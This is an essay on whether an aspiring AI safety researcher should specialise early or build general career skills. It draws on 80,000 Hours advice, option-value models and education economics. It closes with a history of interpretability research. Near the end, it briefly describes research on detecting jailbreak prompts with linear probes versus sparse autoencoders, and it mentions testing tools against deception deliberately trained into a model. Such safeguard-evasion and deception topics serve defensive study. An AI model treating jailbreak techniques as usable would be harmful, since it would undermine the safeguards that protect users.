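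After the charity changed its mind, Benjamin Todd, then its chief executive, said in the podcast episode *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (2020) that he was still "pretty unsure" whether people should generally prefer specialist or transferable career capital. Most of the charity's priority paths favoured specialist capital, and he thought this might be a mistake. He thought the answer depended on how much better placed a specialist would be if today's priorities lasted, how much worse placed she would be if a new problem replaced them, and how much more pressing the new problem was. Like the charity's older guide, he suggested that people who needed both kinds should usually build the transferable kind first. The general careers he was most excited about were the civil service and journalism, rather than consulting.

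### Those who moved into AI early

One of the more persuasive arguments for specialising comes from Todd's own career. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled that in 2015 or 2016 the charity put out what he called a mini call to action, telling people it was a good time to work on AI. OpenAI had just started, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was recent, and the program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. People who followed the advice now often hold senior positions at the main non-profits, in safety research teams and in governments.

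Todd didn't follow this advice. He kept building the effective altruism community because that suited his skills better and he was still very uncertain about AI. A community of people who want to do good in general could move to whichever cause turned out to be most pressing, and he could multiply his effect by recruiting others. He now says, "I almost wish I'd followed that advice more myself". As his timelines shortened, he came to see a stronger case for working on AI directly, and he has spent the last few years doing so.

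Todd's account is limited evidence for specialising early, because he is more likely to notice people who moved into AI and rose than those who burned out, failed to find a job or trained in an approach that other researchers later dropped. A fair test would follow everyone who took the advice to move into AI. For example, 80,000 Hours counted more than 15 people at the end of 2017 who were in graduate school and aiming for technical AI safety research because of its advice, and someone could find out what each of them is doing now. The advice also looks good partly in hindsight. At about the same time, the charity was recommending tech entrepreneurship, which nobody cites as a reason to follow its advice promptly.

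Very few people worked on AI safety in 2016, so those who stayed had years of experience by the time organisations needed senior staff. That advantage is harder to get now, and Todd warned in the same interview that many jobs in the field have become very competitive. The graduate might still rise quickly if the field keeps growing.

Todd's choice wasn't obviously a bad one either. He gave a whole community the option of moving into AI later, and many of its members have since done so, as he did himself. One of his own examples supports general skills. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy at Oxford and worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team before moving into AI ethics and policy. She later headed the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. If Todd is right that people can now make such moves within months, the graduate would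 lose less by waiting to specialise, but also less by specialising in the wrong thing.

### Options that people never use

Specialists also object that many people who build general career capital never do anything with it. In 2025 Fortune interviewed Simon van Teutem, who had interned at two investment banks before writing *The Bermuda Triangle of Talent*, a book about talented graduates who go into finance and consulting. He said they all claim to be taking a banking job to get a foot in the door, but "always end up staying". Torenberg's *Reconsidering Career Optionality* compares people who keep collecting options to someone who spends a lifetime filling the petrol tank without driving anywhere.

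"Always" must be an exaggeration, since 80,000 Hours knew a number of people who had left corporate jobs to work on important problems. But even Ngo conceded that many people keep building career capital without ever using it for their real goals. 80,000 Hours worried that a corporate job might make people more likely to give up on doing good altogether, and thought the best protection might be colleagues who cared about it.

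This risk lowers the value of an option. In the earlier example of two agendas, starting with general skills was worth 8 units of good, against an average of 5 for picking an agenda at once. If the chance that someone who starts with general skills never switches and does no good is above three in eight, picking an agenda at once is better. I don't know how high that chance is for people in AI safety, but it is probably much lower in a government technology unit than in a bank. The graduate could lower it further by deciding in advance when she will reconsider, and by staying in touch with people who would ask her about it.

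In *Optionality and Career Choice*, an essay for Harvard students, Shah argued that people also overestimate how many options they are preserving. The argument uses the optimiser's curse, a result in decision theory. Suppose someone is choosing between ten jobs that are each really worth 5, and her estimates are off by up to 2 in either direction, with every error equally likely. The job that looks best will appear to be worth about 6.6 on average, because it is the one she has overestimated most. If a consulting job appeals to her partly because it seems to keep options open, she has probably overrated those options too.

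The mathematics is right, but it applies just as much to a job that looks best because of its impact. Shah thought it better to overestimate the good one is doing than the options one is keeping, but that preference about which mistake to make doesn't show that specialised jobs are more valuable. I think Torenberg made a better point, that taking risks also creates options, because people learn from them and come to stand out. Founding a company can make someone unique, whereas 315,000 people have a Harvard degree. Two years on a small interpretability team would give the graduate experience that few other applicants have, even for jobs in AI policy.

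### 80,000 Hours' own bet

In 2025, 80,000 Hours made a similar choice for itself. It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 while also advising on many others, but it announced that it would now focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. It thought that companies could plausibly build such a system by 2030, that the time to influence the outcome was limited, and that it didn't have enough staff to cover AI properly alongside everything else. It described this as "taking a bet" that might not succeed. It planned to identify signs that would show the strategy was failing, and said it might reconsider if it learned something new about how AI was likely to develop or how much good the strategy was doing.

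One commenter was excited by the new direction but wanted a separate organisation to pursue it. The charity had spent thirteen years building a reputation and an audience for career advice among people with many different priorities, and the commenter doubted that newer groups could replace it quickly. The commenter also argued that if transformative AI was only five years away, the world would need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to be doing their best work now, whether or not they were thinking about AI. A member of staff replied that the charity had considered a separate website and might still launch one, but that it was deciding what to do with its existing staff and programmes. The charity would keep its older articles online, and work on nuclear or biological risks would still qualify if it helped the transition to advanced AI go better.

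The charity was betting on a cause, which is much safer than betting on a single research agenda. It also sends people into policy, operations and communications, so its bet can succeed even if interpretability fails. The graduate could accept all of its reasoning and still take either job. If she joined the interpretability team, her bet would be narrower than the charity's, and she would have no other programmes to fall back on if it failed. But she has a strong offer to do interpretability research with people who can teach her, and even Lawsen and Ngo thought that starting at once could make sense in that situation.

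## The case for spreading specialised bets across many people

A field of several hundred people can have specialists in ten different agendas, while one researcher who worked on all ten would be mediocre at most of them. On this view, the field as a whole should deal with uncertainty about priorities by spreading specialists across agendas. A graduate can then specialise in interpretability without being sure it will work, provided others specialise in other agendas.

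Benjamin Todd made this argument in the 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues. He asked what the effective altruism community should look like in ten years, and thought that 10,000 McKinsey consultants would be less useful than "10,000 experts in loads of potentially different interesting areas". He then added, more seriously, that the community would want some of both. The comparison favours specialists because consulting is a weak example of a general skill, and 10,000 good civil servants would have been a harder test.

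80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* argues that someone who plans her career as if everyone else's choices were fixed has a good reason to stay flexible, because she can take whichever opportunities other people miss. If everyone plans like this, the community ends up with few experts. 80,000 Hours suggested that people should instead list the opportunities worth taking, work out how the community would best divide itself among them, and move it towards that division. Greg Lewis, who had studied medicine, chose to work on pandemic risks partly for this reason.

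The charity guessed that even if everyone agreed on the most effective area, only about 40 per cent of the community should work in it. It put 23 per cent in the next one or two areas, 15 per cent in neglected areas that might become top priorities later, 12 per cent in research on priorities and 10 per cent in areas with a high chance of success. It warned that any of these figures could be wrong by ten points or more. It said individuals should perhaps be willing to spend several more years training in a specialism than they otherwise would, but that they needn't if the community could easily recruit specialists later.

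### A hundred people and two agendas

Suppose a field has 100 people and two agendas, A and B, only one of which will turn out to matter: A with probability 0.7, or B with probability 0.3. Of these people, *n* specialise in A and the rest in B, and nobody can switch afterwards. The value of the field's work is the square root of the number of people on the right agenda, so four times as many people do only twice as much good. Returns might diminish like this because the first people take the best projects. The average value is then 0.7√*n* + 0.3√(100 − *n*).

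| People in A | People in B | Value if A matters | Value if B matters | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| 97 | 3 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| 84 | 16 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 84 | 4.0 | 9.2 | 5.5 |

At the best split, one more person would add the same expected value to either agenda. This happens when √*n* is 7/3 times √(100 − *n*), which puts about 84 people in A and 16 in B. If everyone starts in A, the first person to move to B lowers A's expected value by about 0.04 and raises B's by 0.3. Unlike the single-person hedge described earlier, this split raises the total expected value, so it makes sense even for people who don't mind risk.

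Splitting people between A and B helps only because returns diminish. If value rose in proportion to the number of people, all 100 should join A. If returns diminished slowly, with value equal to *n* to the power 0.8, the best split would be about 99 to 1, and it would be only 0.3 per cent better than putting everyone in A. Some research may need a large team before it achieves anything, which would be a reason to concentrate. The square root is a convenient assumption, and nobody has measured how quickly returns diminish in AI safety.

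All 100 people could instead build general skills, wait until they know which agenda matters and then all join it. They would produce 10, minus whatever is lost by starting late, so waiting beats the best split's 7.6 only if the late start loses less than about 24 per cent of the value. That condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because 58 people who had specialised in the right agenda from the start would also produce 7.6, so each latecomer would only have to do 58 per cent as much as an early specialist.

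The field can also combine the two approaches. If each latecomer does 60 per cent as much as an early specialist, having everyone wait produces 7.7. Having 46 people specialise in A immediately while 54 wait raises the average to 7.9. Nobody has to specialise in B early, because the people who waited can cover it. This supports Todd's remark about wanting some of both, and fits the claim in 80,000 Hours' *Help build the effective altruism community* that a community with people willing to switch is robust to changes in priorities. If latecomers do less than half as much as early specialists, the field should also have some early specialists in B.

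The example also assumes that work on one agenda does not harm the other. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that this assumption can be false, because work that promotes alignment on one understanding of the term may be counterproductive on another. Suppose that, if A turns out to matter, each person in B has cancelled the work of one person in A. The 84 to 16 split then averages slightly less than 7.0, so putting everyone in A would be slightly better. Putting only four people in B would still be better than putting none there.

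### Crowding into the same agenda

Nobody knows the right split of effort across AI safety agendas, but the actual split is very uneven. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a project of Arb Research, lists 44 outputs for sparse coding, an interpretability method that tries to break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. It lists 10 for agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical work on concepts such as agency, and 6 for debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge what is true. These are rough counts of publications, not people. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and acknowledged mostly capturing work that is easy to write up, so the counts probably understate the theoretical agendas.

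An uneven split can be good. The best split in the example is more than five to one, and a split of 97 to 3 lowers the field's average by only 0.2. Crowding into the less promising agenda does far more damage. With 84 people in B, the average falls to 5.5, which is lower than if nobody worked on B.

Newcomers may crowd into the same areas partly by imitating others. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* argues that people copy those who look successful, and that researchers in areas like interpretability have more money, more confidence and faster-growing groups of colleagues than those doing older philosophical and mathematical work. This is plausible, though the essay's evidence is mostly general observation about human nature. Some convergence is useful. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) points out that scientists need shared standards to judge each other's work at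 all, but as they adopt the same questions and methods, their choices become more conservative and gather in "highly trafficked problem areas".

People who start with different ideas may still converge on similar work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams of five AI research agents looked for ways to make a small model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards. Teams received no human idea, one shared idea, or a different idea for each agent. Over seven runs of each type, neither kind of guidance helped, and the teams given five ideas converged on similar methods anyway. The agents could drop an idea at any time, which is harder for a person who has trained in one method for years. Human specialists may therefore be better at keeping a field diverse, though to their own disadvantage.

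Funders could correct crowding or make it worse. *The geography of novel and atypical research*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that the European Research Council's selection process penalised high-risk research, and that a Swiss funding programme gave lower ratings to scientists with a record of novel work. It also cites evidence from Japan that competitive grants were associated with more novel research than internal funding was, but only among high-status scientists. These are all academic funders, and philanthropists who care about AI risk may behave differently.

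AI safety funding is also concentrated. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is a little over half of that year's total for all listed funders, although the bulletin's figures are often best guesses and count some money twice. If such a large funder loses interest in an agenda, the people working on it may struggle to continue. But it is also better placed than anyone else to spread its bets deliberately. It can pay for sixteen people to work on B even if it thinks A is more likely to matter.

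### Nobody assigns the roles

In the example, somebody has to tell 16 people to specialise in B. No one in AI safety has that authority. To reach the same result without it, each person would need to know what the others were doing. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the first edition of Arb's survey, said that the field had almost no common knowledge of who was working on what, or of which projects people had abandoned and why.

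80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* shows how a person's best job can depend on other people's choices. Carlie would do 2 units of good in research or 7 in outreach, while Dave would do 1 or 4. If there is room for only one person in each job, Carlie should do outreach and Dave should do research, for a total of 8. This is true even though Dave is worse at research than Carlie and would do more good in outreach if he were on his own. But if Dave insists on outreach, Carlie would add nothing by joining him, so she should do research, and their total falls to 6.

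In an ideal market, higher pay would draw people towards the jobs where they were most needed, but the charity noted that people trying to do good have no such signal to guide them. It thought matching everyone to the best role was impractical, because the ideal allocation is very hard to work out and not everyone would be willing to move. It suggested that people ask employers how they compare with the other candidates, and what those candidates would do if they didn't get the job. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at* is more sceptical. It argues that people also need to know the demand for each role, and that in its author's experience the theory of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them.

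Training programmes do some of the matching. MATS, a fellowship that places new AI safety researchers with mentors, had 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 1,683 of them were interested in empirical research and 687 in theory, and applicants could choose both. Choosing the less popular field didn't obviously improve an applicant's chances, since about 6 per cent of those who chose empirical research got an offer, compared with 5 per cent for theory. Of the 108 people who accepted a place, 40 joined their first-choice mentor or team and 66 joined one of their top three, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. This process can fill the places mentors offer, but it doesn't determine how many people should work on each agenda.

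Coordination might not require much sacrifice if somebody organised it. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) tested ways of suggesting research directions to a group. Giving each researcher the best-fitting idea produced a lot of overlap. Choosing ideas with the whole group in mind reduced the overlap substantially and kept 99.9 per cent of the score for fit. However, the paper tested only suggestions, and persuading someone to spend five years on one is much harder.

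### Who pays when a bet fails

Each of the 16 specialists in B has a 70 per cent chance of having trained for an agenda that turns out not to matter. The field is better off on average because they took that risk, but if A turns out to matter instead, they don't share in the A specialists' salaries, contacts or reputation. An investor can spread the risk by owning shares in two rival companies, but a researcher has only one career, and if her bet fails she may have to retrain in her thirties with little to show a new employer. Someone who cares only about the total amount of good might accept this, but she still needs an income.

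This is one reason to expect too few people to choose unpopular agendas. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) found that the extra rewards for risky research didn't, on average, justify the risk to the scientist. It suggested funding scientists rather than projects, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does, so that a person's income doesn't depend on one idea. AI safety has a partial equivalent in grants for career development and transitions, which BlueDot Impact took over from Coefficient Giving in September 2026. Such a grant might pay for a B specialist to retrain, but it can't make up for the years she spent on B.

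### Compromises for one person

A person can reduce this risk by building general skills first and specialising later, as Todd and the charity's older guide suggested. But she gives up early experience in the specialism, and others may have taken the jobs by the time she specialises. *The career and the community* raised the same worry about people who leave to build expertise elsewhere and later return.

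The order also matters less than which moves are hard to reverse. 80,000 Hours' *Planning to adapt* points out that returning to academia after leaving it with a PhD is difficult, so people who think academia might be their best long-term option should usually stay for the time being. For the same reason, the graduate might keep more options open by starting with interpretability, even though it is the more specialised job.

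She could also choose a specialism with good fallback jobs. Todd thought many of 80,000 Hours' priority paths had them, which was one reason the charity had worried less about recommending those paths despite its uncertainty about causes. If interpretability stopped looking useful, the graduate could probably use her machine learning skills on another safety team. *Planning to adapt* recommends having a Plan B, such as a nearby path, and a Plan Z for when everything goes wrong, such as living on savings or returning to an old job. A Plan Z protects her income but may do nothing to reduce the risks from AI.

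Insisting on good fallbacks also rules out some of the work that a spread of bets is supposed to cover. Many employers want people who can train and study neural networks, but few want experts in agent foundations. If every newcomer chooses a specialism that other employers value, they will all join the same few agendas, and the field will have nobody ready to work on a different agenda if it turns out to matter.

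## When waiting to specialise pays: a worked calculation

In the 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, Todd compared specialist and transferable skills in two situations twenty years ahead. Either today's best guess about priorities still holds, or a new problem, which he called "cause X", has become more pressing. If cause X is only slightly more pressing, it hardly matters that a specialist can't switch to it. Todd admitted partway through that the comparison was hard to follow, and he put no numbers on it. With some invented numbers, it is easier to see how much depends on the specialist's lead in the first situation and her lag in the second.

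### The break-even point

Suppose two people each have ten years in which their work can affect how AI turns out. Both spend the first two years training, one in today's top priority and the other in general skills. At the end of the second year they learn whether the priority has changed, which happens with probability *q*. If it hasn't, the specialist produces 1 unit of good a year for the remaining eight years. If it has, her old speciality is useless, so she retrains for three years and then produces 1 unit a year for five. Either way, the generalist needs one more year to specialise in whatever matters then, and produces 1 unit a year for the remaining seven.

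The specialist's average is 8(1 − *q*) + 5*q*, or 8 − 3*q*. The generalist produces 7 in either case. The generalist therefore produces more on average if *q* is greater than 1/3.

This threshold is the ratio of the two retraining times. The generalist always spends one extra year, while the specialist spends three, but only if the priority changes. The threshold would be the same with thirty years in total instead of ten. A one-in-three chance over two years is equivalent to about 18 per cent a year, so the graduate would have to think priorities are quite unstable for general skills to be the better choice in this version of the model.

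The threshold falls if priorities can change more than once. Suppose they may change again at the end of year six, also with probability *q*, and the generalist's skills haven't faded, so she can again switch in one year while the specialist needs three. The specialist's average is now 8 − 6*q* and the generalist's is 7 − *q*, which makes the threshold 1/5. General skills are therefore worth more to someone who expects several reversals, as in Bostrom's nanotechnology example, than to someone who expects one.

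### How much better the new priority is

If the new priority is worth twice as much per year as the old one, the specialist's average becomes 8 + 2*q* and the generalist's 7 + 7*q*. The threshold falls to 1/5, because the two extra years the generalist spends on the new priority count double. If it is worth five times as much, the threshold is 1/11. Someone who believes that the most important problem in AI is probably still unnoticed could reasonably choose general skills, even if she thinks it unlikely that anyone will discover it in the next two years.

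All of this assumes that the old priority becomes worthless, which often won't happen. Interpretability might stay as useful as it is today while researchers find something better. The specialist can then ignore the new priority and still produce 8 units. If the new work is worth 10 per cent more per year, the generalist produces only 7.7 units on it, so specialising is better however likely the change is. If it is worth 50 per cent more, the generalist produces 10.5, and the specialist still does better by staying in interpretability than by retraining, which would bring 7.5. The threshold is then about 0.29. Todd was right that a slightly better cause doesn't matter much, if "slightly" means up to about 14 per cent better in this model.

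The graduate should therefore count only the changes that would make her want to leave when she estimates how likely priorities are to change. An agenda can drop several places in everybody's ranking without making her want to leave.

### Less time to work with

With a shorter horizon, a specialist may not have time to retrain. Suppose that after a change she can stay on the old priority and still do 20 per cent as much good as before, perhaps because some of her methods are useful for other things. With ten years in all, she would still retrain, because that brings 5 units and staying brings only 1.6. With five years in all, retraining would take up all the time she has left, so she stays and produces 0.6 units.

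| Years in all | Specialist, no change | Specialist, after a change | Generalist | General skills win if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | never |

With three years, the generalist finishes specialising just as time runs out, so specialising from the start is always better. The threshold rises very quickly as the time available falls from six years to three. Two people who agree about how often priorities change could therefore give the graduate opposite advice because one expects six years and the other four.

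The 20 per cent figure and the training times are only assumptions. If the generalist could specialise in six months, she would produce something even within a three-year horizon, and the threshold for a ten-year horizon would fall from 1/3 to 1/6. In the model, a general skill is useful mainly because it lets her specialise quickly, and two years of pleasant but undemanding work might not give her that ability.

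### When the news arrives

So far, both people have learned whether the old agenda has failed just as they finish training. Suppose instead that any failure has happened by then, but nobody finds out until a year later. The specialist wastes that year if the agenda has failed, but does useful work if it hasn't. The generalist waits for the news before specialising, so she ends up with 6 units instead of 7. The threshold rises to 1/2, or to 3/5 if the news is two years late. Both thresholds would be somewhat lower if the generalist did something useful while she waited.

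The news may also never come, because two years of research could easily leave people disagreeing about interpretability as much as they do now. If there is only an even chance that those years settle the question, and otherwise nobody ever finds out, the threshold is again 1/2. If there is no chance that they settle it, the generalist has to guess. Assuming that today's priority is still the best guess, she produces 7(1 − *q*) on average, against 8(1 − *q*) for the specialist who made the same guess two years earlier. Her option is then worth nothing, so she gains nothing from the extra year.

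The graduate should therefore be able to name a result that would change her mind. A plausible example is a test of whether interpretability tools catch deception that researchers deliberately trained into a model. If she can't think of any such result that might appear within two years, she should treat the chance of useful news as low.

### The theory of waiting

This calculation draws on two lines of economic research. One is on quasi-option value, and began with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The OECD chapter applies the idea to land and to "dedicated" investments, meaning equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. A specialised skill is similar, although a person can retrain.

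Twenty years later, Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), applied similar reasoning to firms deciding when to build factories or develop products. Economists call this approach real options, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that could build a factory has a similar right, which it gives up when it builds.

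Suppose a firm can build a factory that costs 100 and makes one widget a year for ever, starting immediately. A widget sells for 10 today. From next year the price will be either 15 or 5 permanently, with even odds. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected income is worth 110 today, so building now brings an average profit of 10. If the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has risen. That brings a profit of 65 half the time and nothing the other half, which is worth about 29.5 in today's money, much more than the profit from building now. Similarly, even if the graduate is right that interpretability is the best bet today, committing to it today could be a mistake.

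Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two theories are formally equivalent. If *A* and *B* are the values of two later choices, both reduce to the same expression:

E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

Here E means the average over what might happen. The left-hand term is the average result for someone who learns which choice is better before choosing. The right-hand term is the average result for someone who has to choose without knowing, and so picks the choice with the better average. The difference is never negative, because a person can always ignore news, and it is zero if no news comes.

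Applying the same expression to the ten-year model gives the generalist's option a value of 7*q*, the difference between the 7 she gets with news and the 7(1 − *q*) she would get without it. The specialist also has an option, worth 5*q*, because she can retrain. General skills therefore add only 2*q* of option value, compared with the 1 − *q* by which the specialist would be ahead if neither ever heard any news. The two are equal when *q* is 1/3, as before. Much of what the generalist could do later would also be open to the specialist, only more slowly, but people who defend general skills often count all of it as a benefit of the generalist's training.

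### Estimates from education

Economists have estimated option value for students, who also commit years before they know what suits them. More than a quarter of American men who finished high school used to start college and leave before completing a fourth year, even though less than four years of college added very little to lifetime earnings. Enrolling makes sense if it is partly a way to find out how college will go, though it would look like a mistake if students knew that in advance.

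Stange (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment*, tested this explanation on the transcripts and survey answers of 2,055 men from the high school class of 1992. In his model, a student decides each year whether to continue, after seeing his grades and learning about his tastes and job prospects. Stange fitted the model to the students' actual choices, then simulated what would have happened if they had to commit to a number of years before enrolling. They were worse off by an average of $14,900 in 1992 dollars, or 14 per cent of the total value of the opportunity to go to college. Other versions of the model gave shares between 12 and 19 per cent, although one put the average loss at $44,600.

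The option was worth most to students of moderate ability, at up to $25,000, and almost nothing to the weakest students, who were unlikely to go to college whatever they learned. About 60 per cent of the option's average value came from what students found out in their first year. If careers in AI safety work similarly, the option is worth most to people who are torn, like the graduate, and a fairly short trial could provide much of the benefit.

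But Stange measured the value of being able to leave college, and assumed that people who went straight to work had no comparable chance to learn and change course. If they could learn as much about themselves at work and switch as easily, enrolling would have no net option value. The specialist's ability to retrain reduces the advantage of general skills in the same way.

*Sequential Choices, Option Values, and the Returns to Education* (Bhuller, Eisenhauer and Mendel, 2022) allows for people who leave education and come back. Using several decades of Norwegian schooling and earnings records, it finds that option value was a sizeable part of the value of educational choices, especially in the year just before someone completed an academic qualification. Among high-ability people who could take an eleventh year of academic schooling, more than 90 per cent would not have completed it without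 the chance to go on to a diploma. The paper's measure of option value is broader than Stange's, because it includes the value of a next step that students may have expected to take all along. The finding also suggests that some training is worth having mainly for what it leads to. The graduate might ask what she would be qualified for after two years in the policy unit but not after one.

These studies are about how long to stay in education, but *The Major Decision* (Bridet and Leighton, 2015) is about when to specialise, which is closer to the graduate's problem. It models American students who can either take courses in several fields, and so learn which one suits them, or concentrate on one and build skills in it faster. Bridet and Leighton fitted the model to people who had graduated in science, engineering or business in 1992–93, then simulated a rule that everyone must choose a field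 on entering college, as many European students do. Under this rule, the share of people working in the field that suited them best fell from 77 to 70 per cent, and expected lifetime earnings fell by 1.5 per cent.

These results come from a preliminary draft, and the model was bound to show some loss because the rule removed a choice without any offsetting benefit. A loss of 1.5 per cent is still small, given that people in their best field earned about 20 per cent more than equally educated people who weren't in theirs. Most people ended up in the right field under either rule. The study also found that students who took longest to choose tended to be those for whom the evidence had stayed unclear. They therefore often chose on weaker information than students who had decided early, which is a reason not to expect too much from waiting.

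English students traditionally choose their subject before university, while Scottish students first take several subjects for two years. Malamud's *Discovering One's Talent* found that Scottish graduates were less likely to move into an occupation unrelated to their degree, which suggests that the broader start helped them choose. But Malamud's *Breadth vs. Depth* (2010) found no significant difference in average pay between 1980 graduates of the two systems, either one or six years later. In pay, at least, the Scots' better choices seem to have roughly made up for the specialised training they gave up.

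Option value in education therefore looks fairly modest, and on some measures the losses from waiting cancel it out. The comparison with AI safety is loose. Students are mostly learning about themselves, and the relative value of engineering and biology doesn't usually reverse while they are at university. The graduate is uncertain about the field as well as herself, so she may have more to learn. Pay is also a poor guide to how much good someone does.

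### What the model leaves out

Accounting for the fact that people get better at their work by doing it barely changes the threshold. Suppose that each year on the same priority raises a person's output by a tenth of its starting level. The specialist then produces 10.8 units if the priority lasts and 6 if it changes, against 9.1 for the generalist, and the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.35. Experience makes an early start more valuable, but it also increases the output a displaced specialist loses during three years of retraining, and the two effects nearly cancel.

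A more serious problem is that doing the work may be the only way to learn what you are waiting to find out. *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information about the consequences of developing land arrives whether or not anyone develops it. This assumption fits someone waiting to see whether a research agenda succeeds, because other people's results will tell her. If everyone waited there would be no results, which is one reason the field needs some early specialists. But the assumption doesn't fit a graduate who wants to know whether she would be good at interpretability. Two years in a government department won't tell her that, so she would learn more by taking the specialised job.

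The model also assumes that every change of priority is equally disruptive, although skills often overlap. An interpretability researcher who moves to another kind of experimental work on neural networks might need one year to retrain, not three. If every change took one year, the specialist could switch as fast as the generalist, and general skills would never be the better choice. If half the changes took one year and the rest took three, the threshold would be 1/2. Bridet and Leighton found considerable overlap even between broad fields, since ten years after graduation employers paid workers for education in an unrelated field at about 90 per cent of the rate for education in a related one.

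In the model, the generalist is one year away from every job, but general skills also overlap more with some specialised skills than with others. Suppose that after two years in the policy unit the graduate would need one more year for a new priority in governance, but two for interpretability. She would then produce 6 units if interpretability stayed the priority and 7 if governance replaced it. The threshold for taking the policy job would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, or to 3/5 if she needed three years to get into interpretability. She should therefore ask which priorities might replace interpretability, as well as how likely it is to be replaced.

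Finally, the generalist in the model always specialises as soon as the news arrives. Malamud cites a complaint that American undergraduates, who can choose when to specialise, take incoherent courses and experiment too much. The same could happen to someone who keeps waiting for slightly better evidence, or who comes to enjoy a job she took to keep her options open. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the generalist never specialises and does no good, her average falls to 6.3 and the threshold rises to 0.57. If the chance is 20 per cent, the threshold is 0.8. Above 29 per cent, specialising is better even if the priority is certain to change.

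These figures undervalue people who remain generalists, because a good manager or civil servant can do a lot of good without ever specialising. Some evidence also suggests that people with general training change occupation when they have a reason to. Smeets, Tian and Traiberman (2025), in *Field Choice, Skill Specificity, and Labor Market Disruptions*, estimated from Danish records that graduates in general fields such as business administration were about six times as likely to leave their occupation after a 1 per cent fall in wages as graduates in highly specialised fields such as healthcare. But the Danish graduates were responding to their own pay. A fall in the value of the graduate's work for AI safety wouldn't show up in her salary, so she would have to notice it herself and then give up a job that was otherwise going well.

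## How often research agendas in AI safety have been reversed

The calculation above depends on *q*, the chance that a specialist's priority changes during her two years of training, and there is no good estimate of it. Changes in priorities are best documented in interpretability, where researchers often publish their changes of mind. Since 2020 many of them have given up studying single neurons, worked for years on a replacement and then lost confidence in it. In the autumn of 2026 some went back to studying neurons.

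### From neurons to features

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from earlier in the network and outputs one number, its activation. The obvious way to study a network is to find out what makes each neuron activate strongly. In an early image-recognition model called InceptionV1, some neurons were easy to describe this way, but others weren't. The most famous of the others responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they seem to respond to several unrelated things.

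The leading explanation was superposition. A layer of 512 neurons can represent only 512 directions at exact right angles to each other, but many more at nearly right angles. A network with more concepts than neurons could therefore give each concept its own direction, spread across many neurons, with a little interference between concepts. If networks do this, which concepts share a neuron is largely arbitrary, and studying neurons one by one won't reveal much.

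One response was to design networks with neurons that are easier to understand. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes how the company tried this in 2022 by changing the function that computes each activation. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35 to 60 per cent, but the change may have made some other concepts harder to find.

The response that caught on was to stop using neurons as the basic unit. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron wasn't a natural unit for human understanding, and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of "features":

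*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *x* is the list of activations in one layer, each *d* is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern at a given moment. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce *x* accurately while keeping nearly all the *f*s at zero. In the paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

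According to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, the branch of interpretability that tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in the five years to 2025. Many of them worked on sparse autoencoders.

### Google DeepMind's retreat

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a task that people outside interpretability cared about: detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, even when the user added a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round the model's safeguards. The team compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activations and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. They trained both kinds of detector on about 4,000 labelled prompts, then tested them on 3,850 more from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared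 in training.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. A detector that used about twenty features could fit them, but it performed clearly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected clean features to help. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

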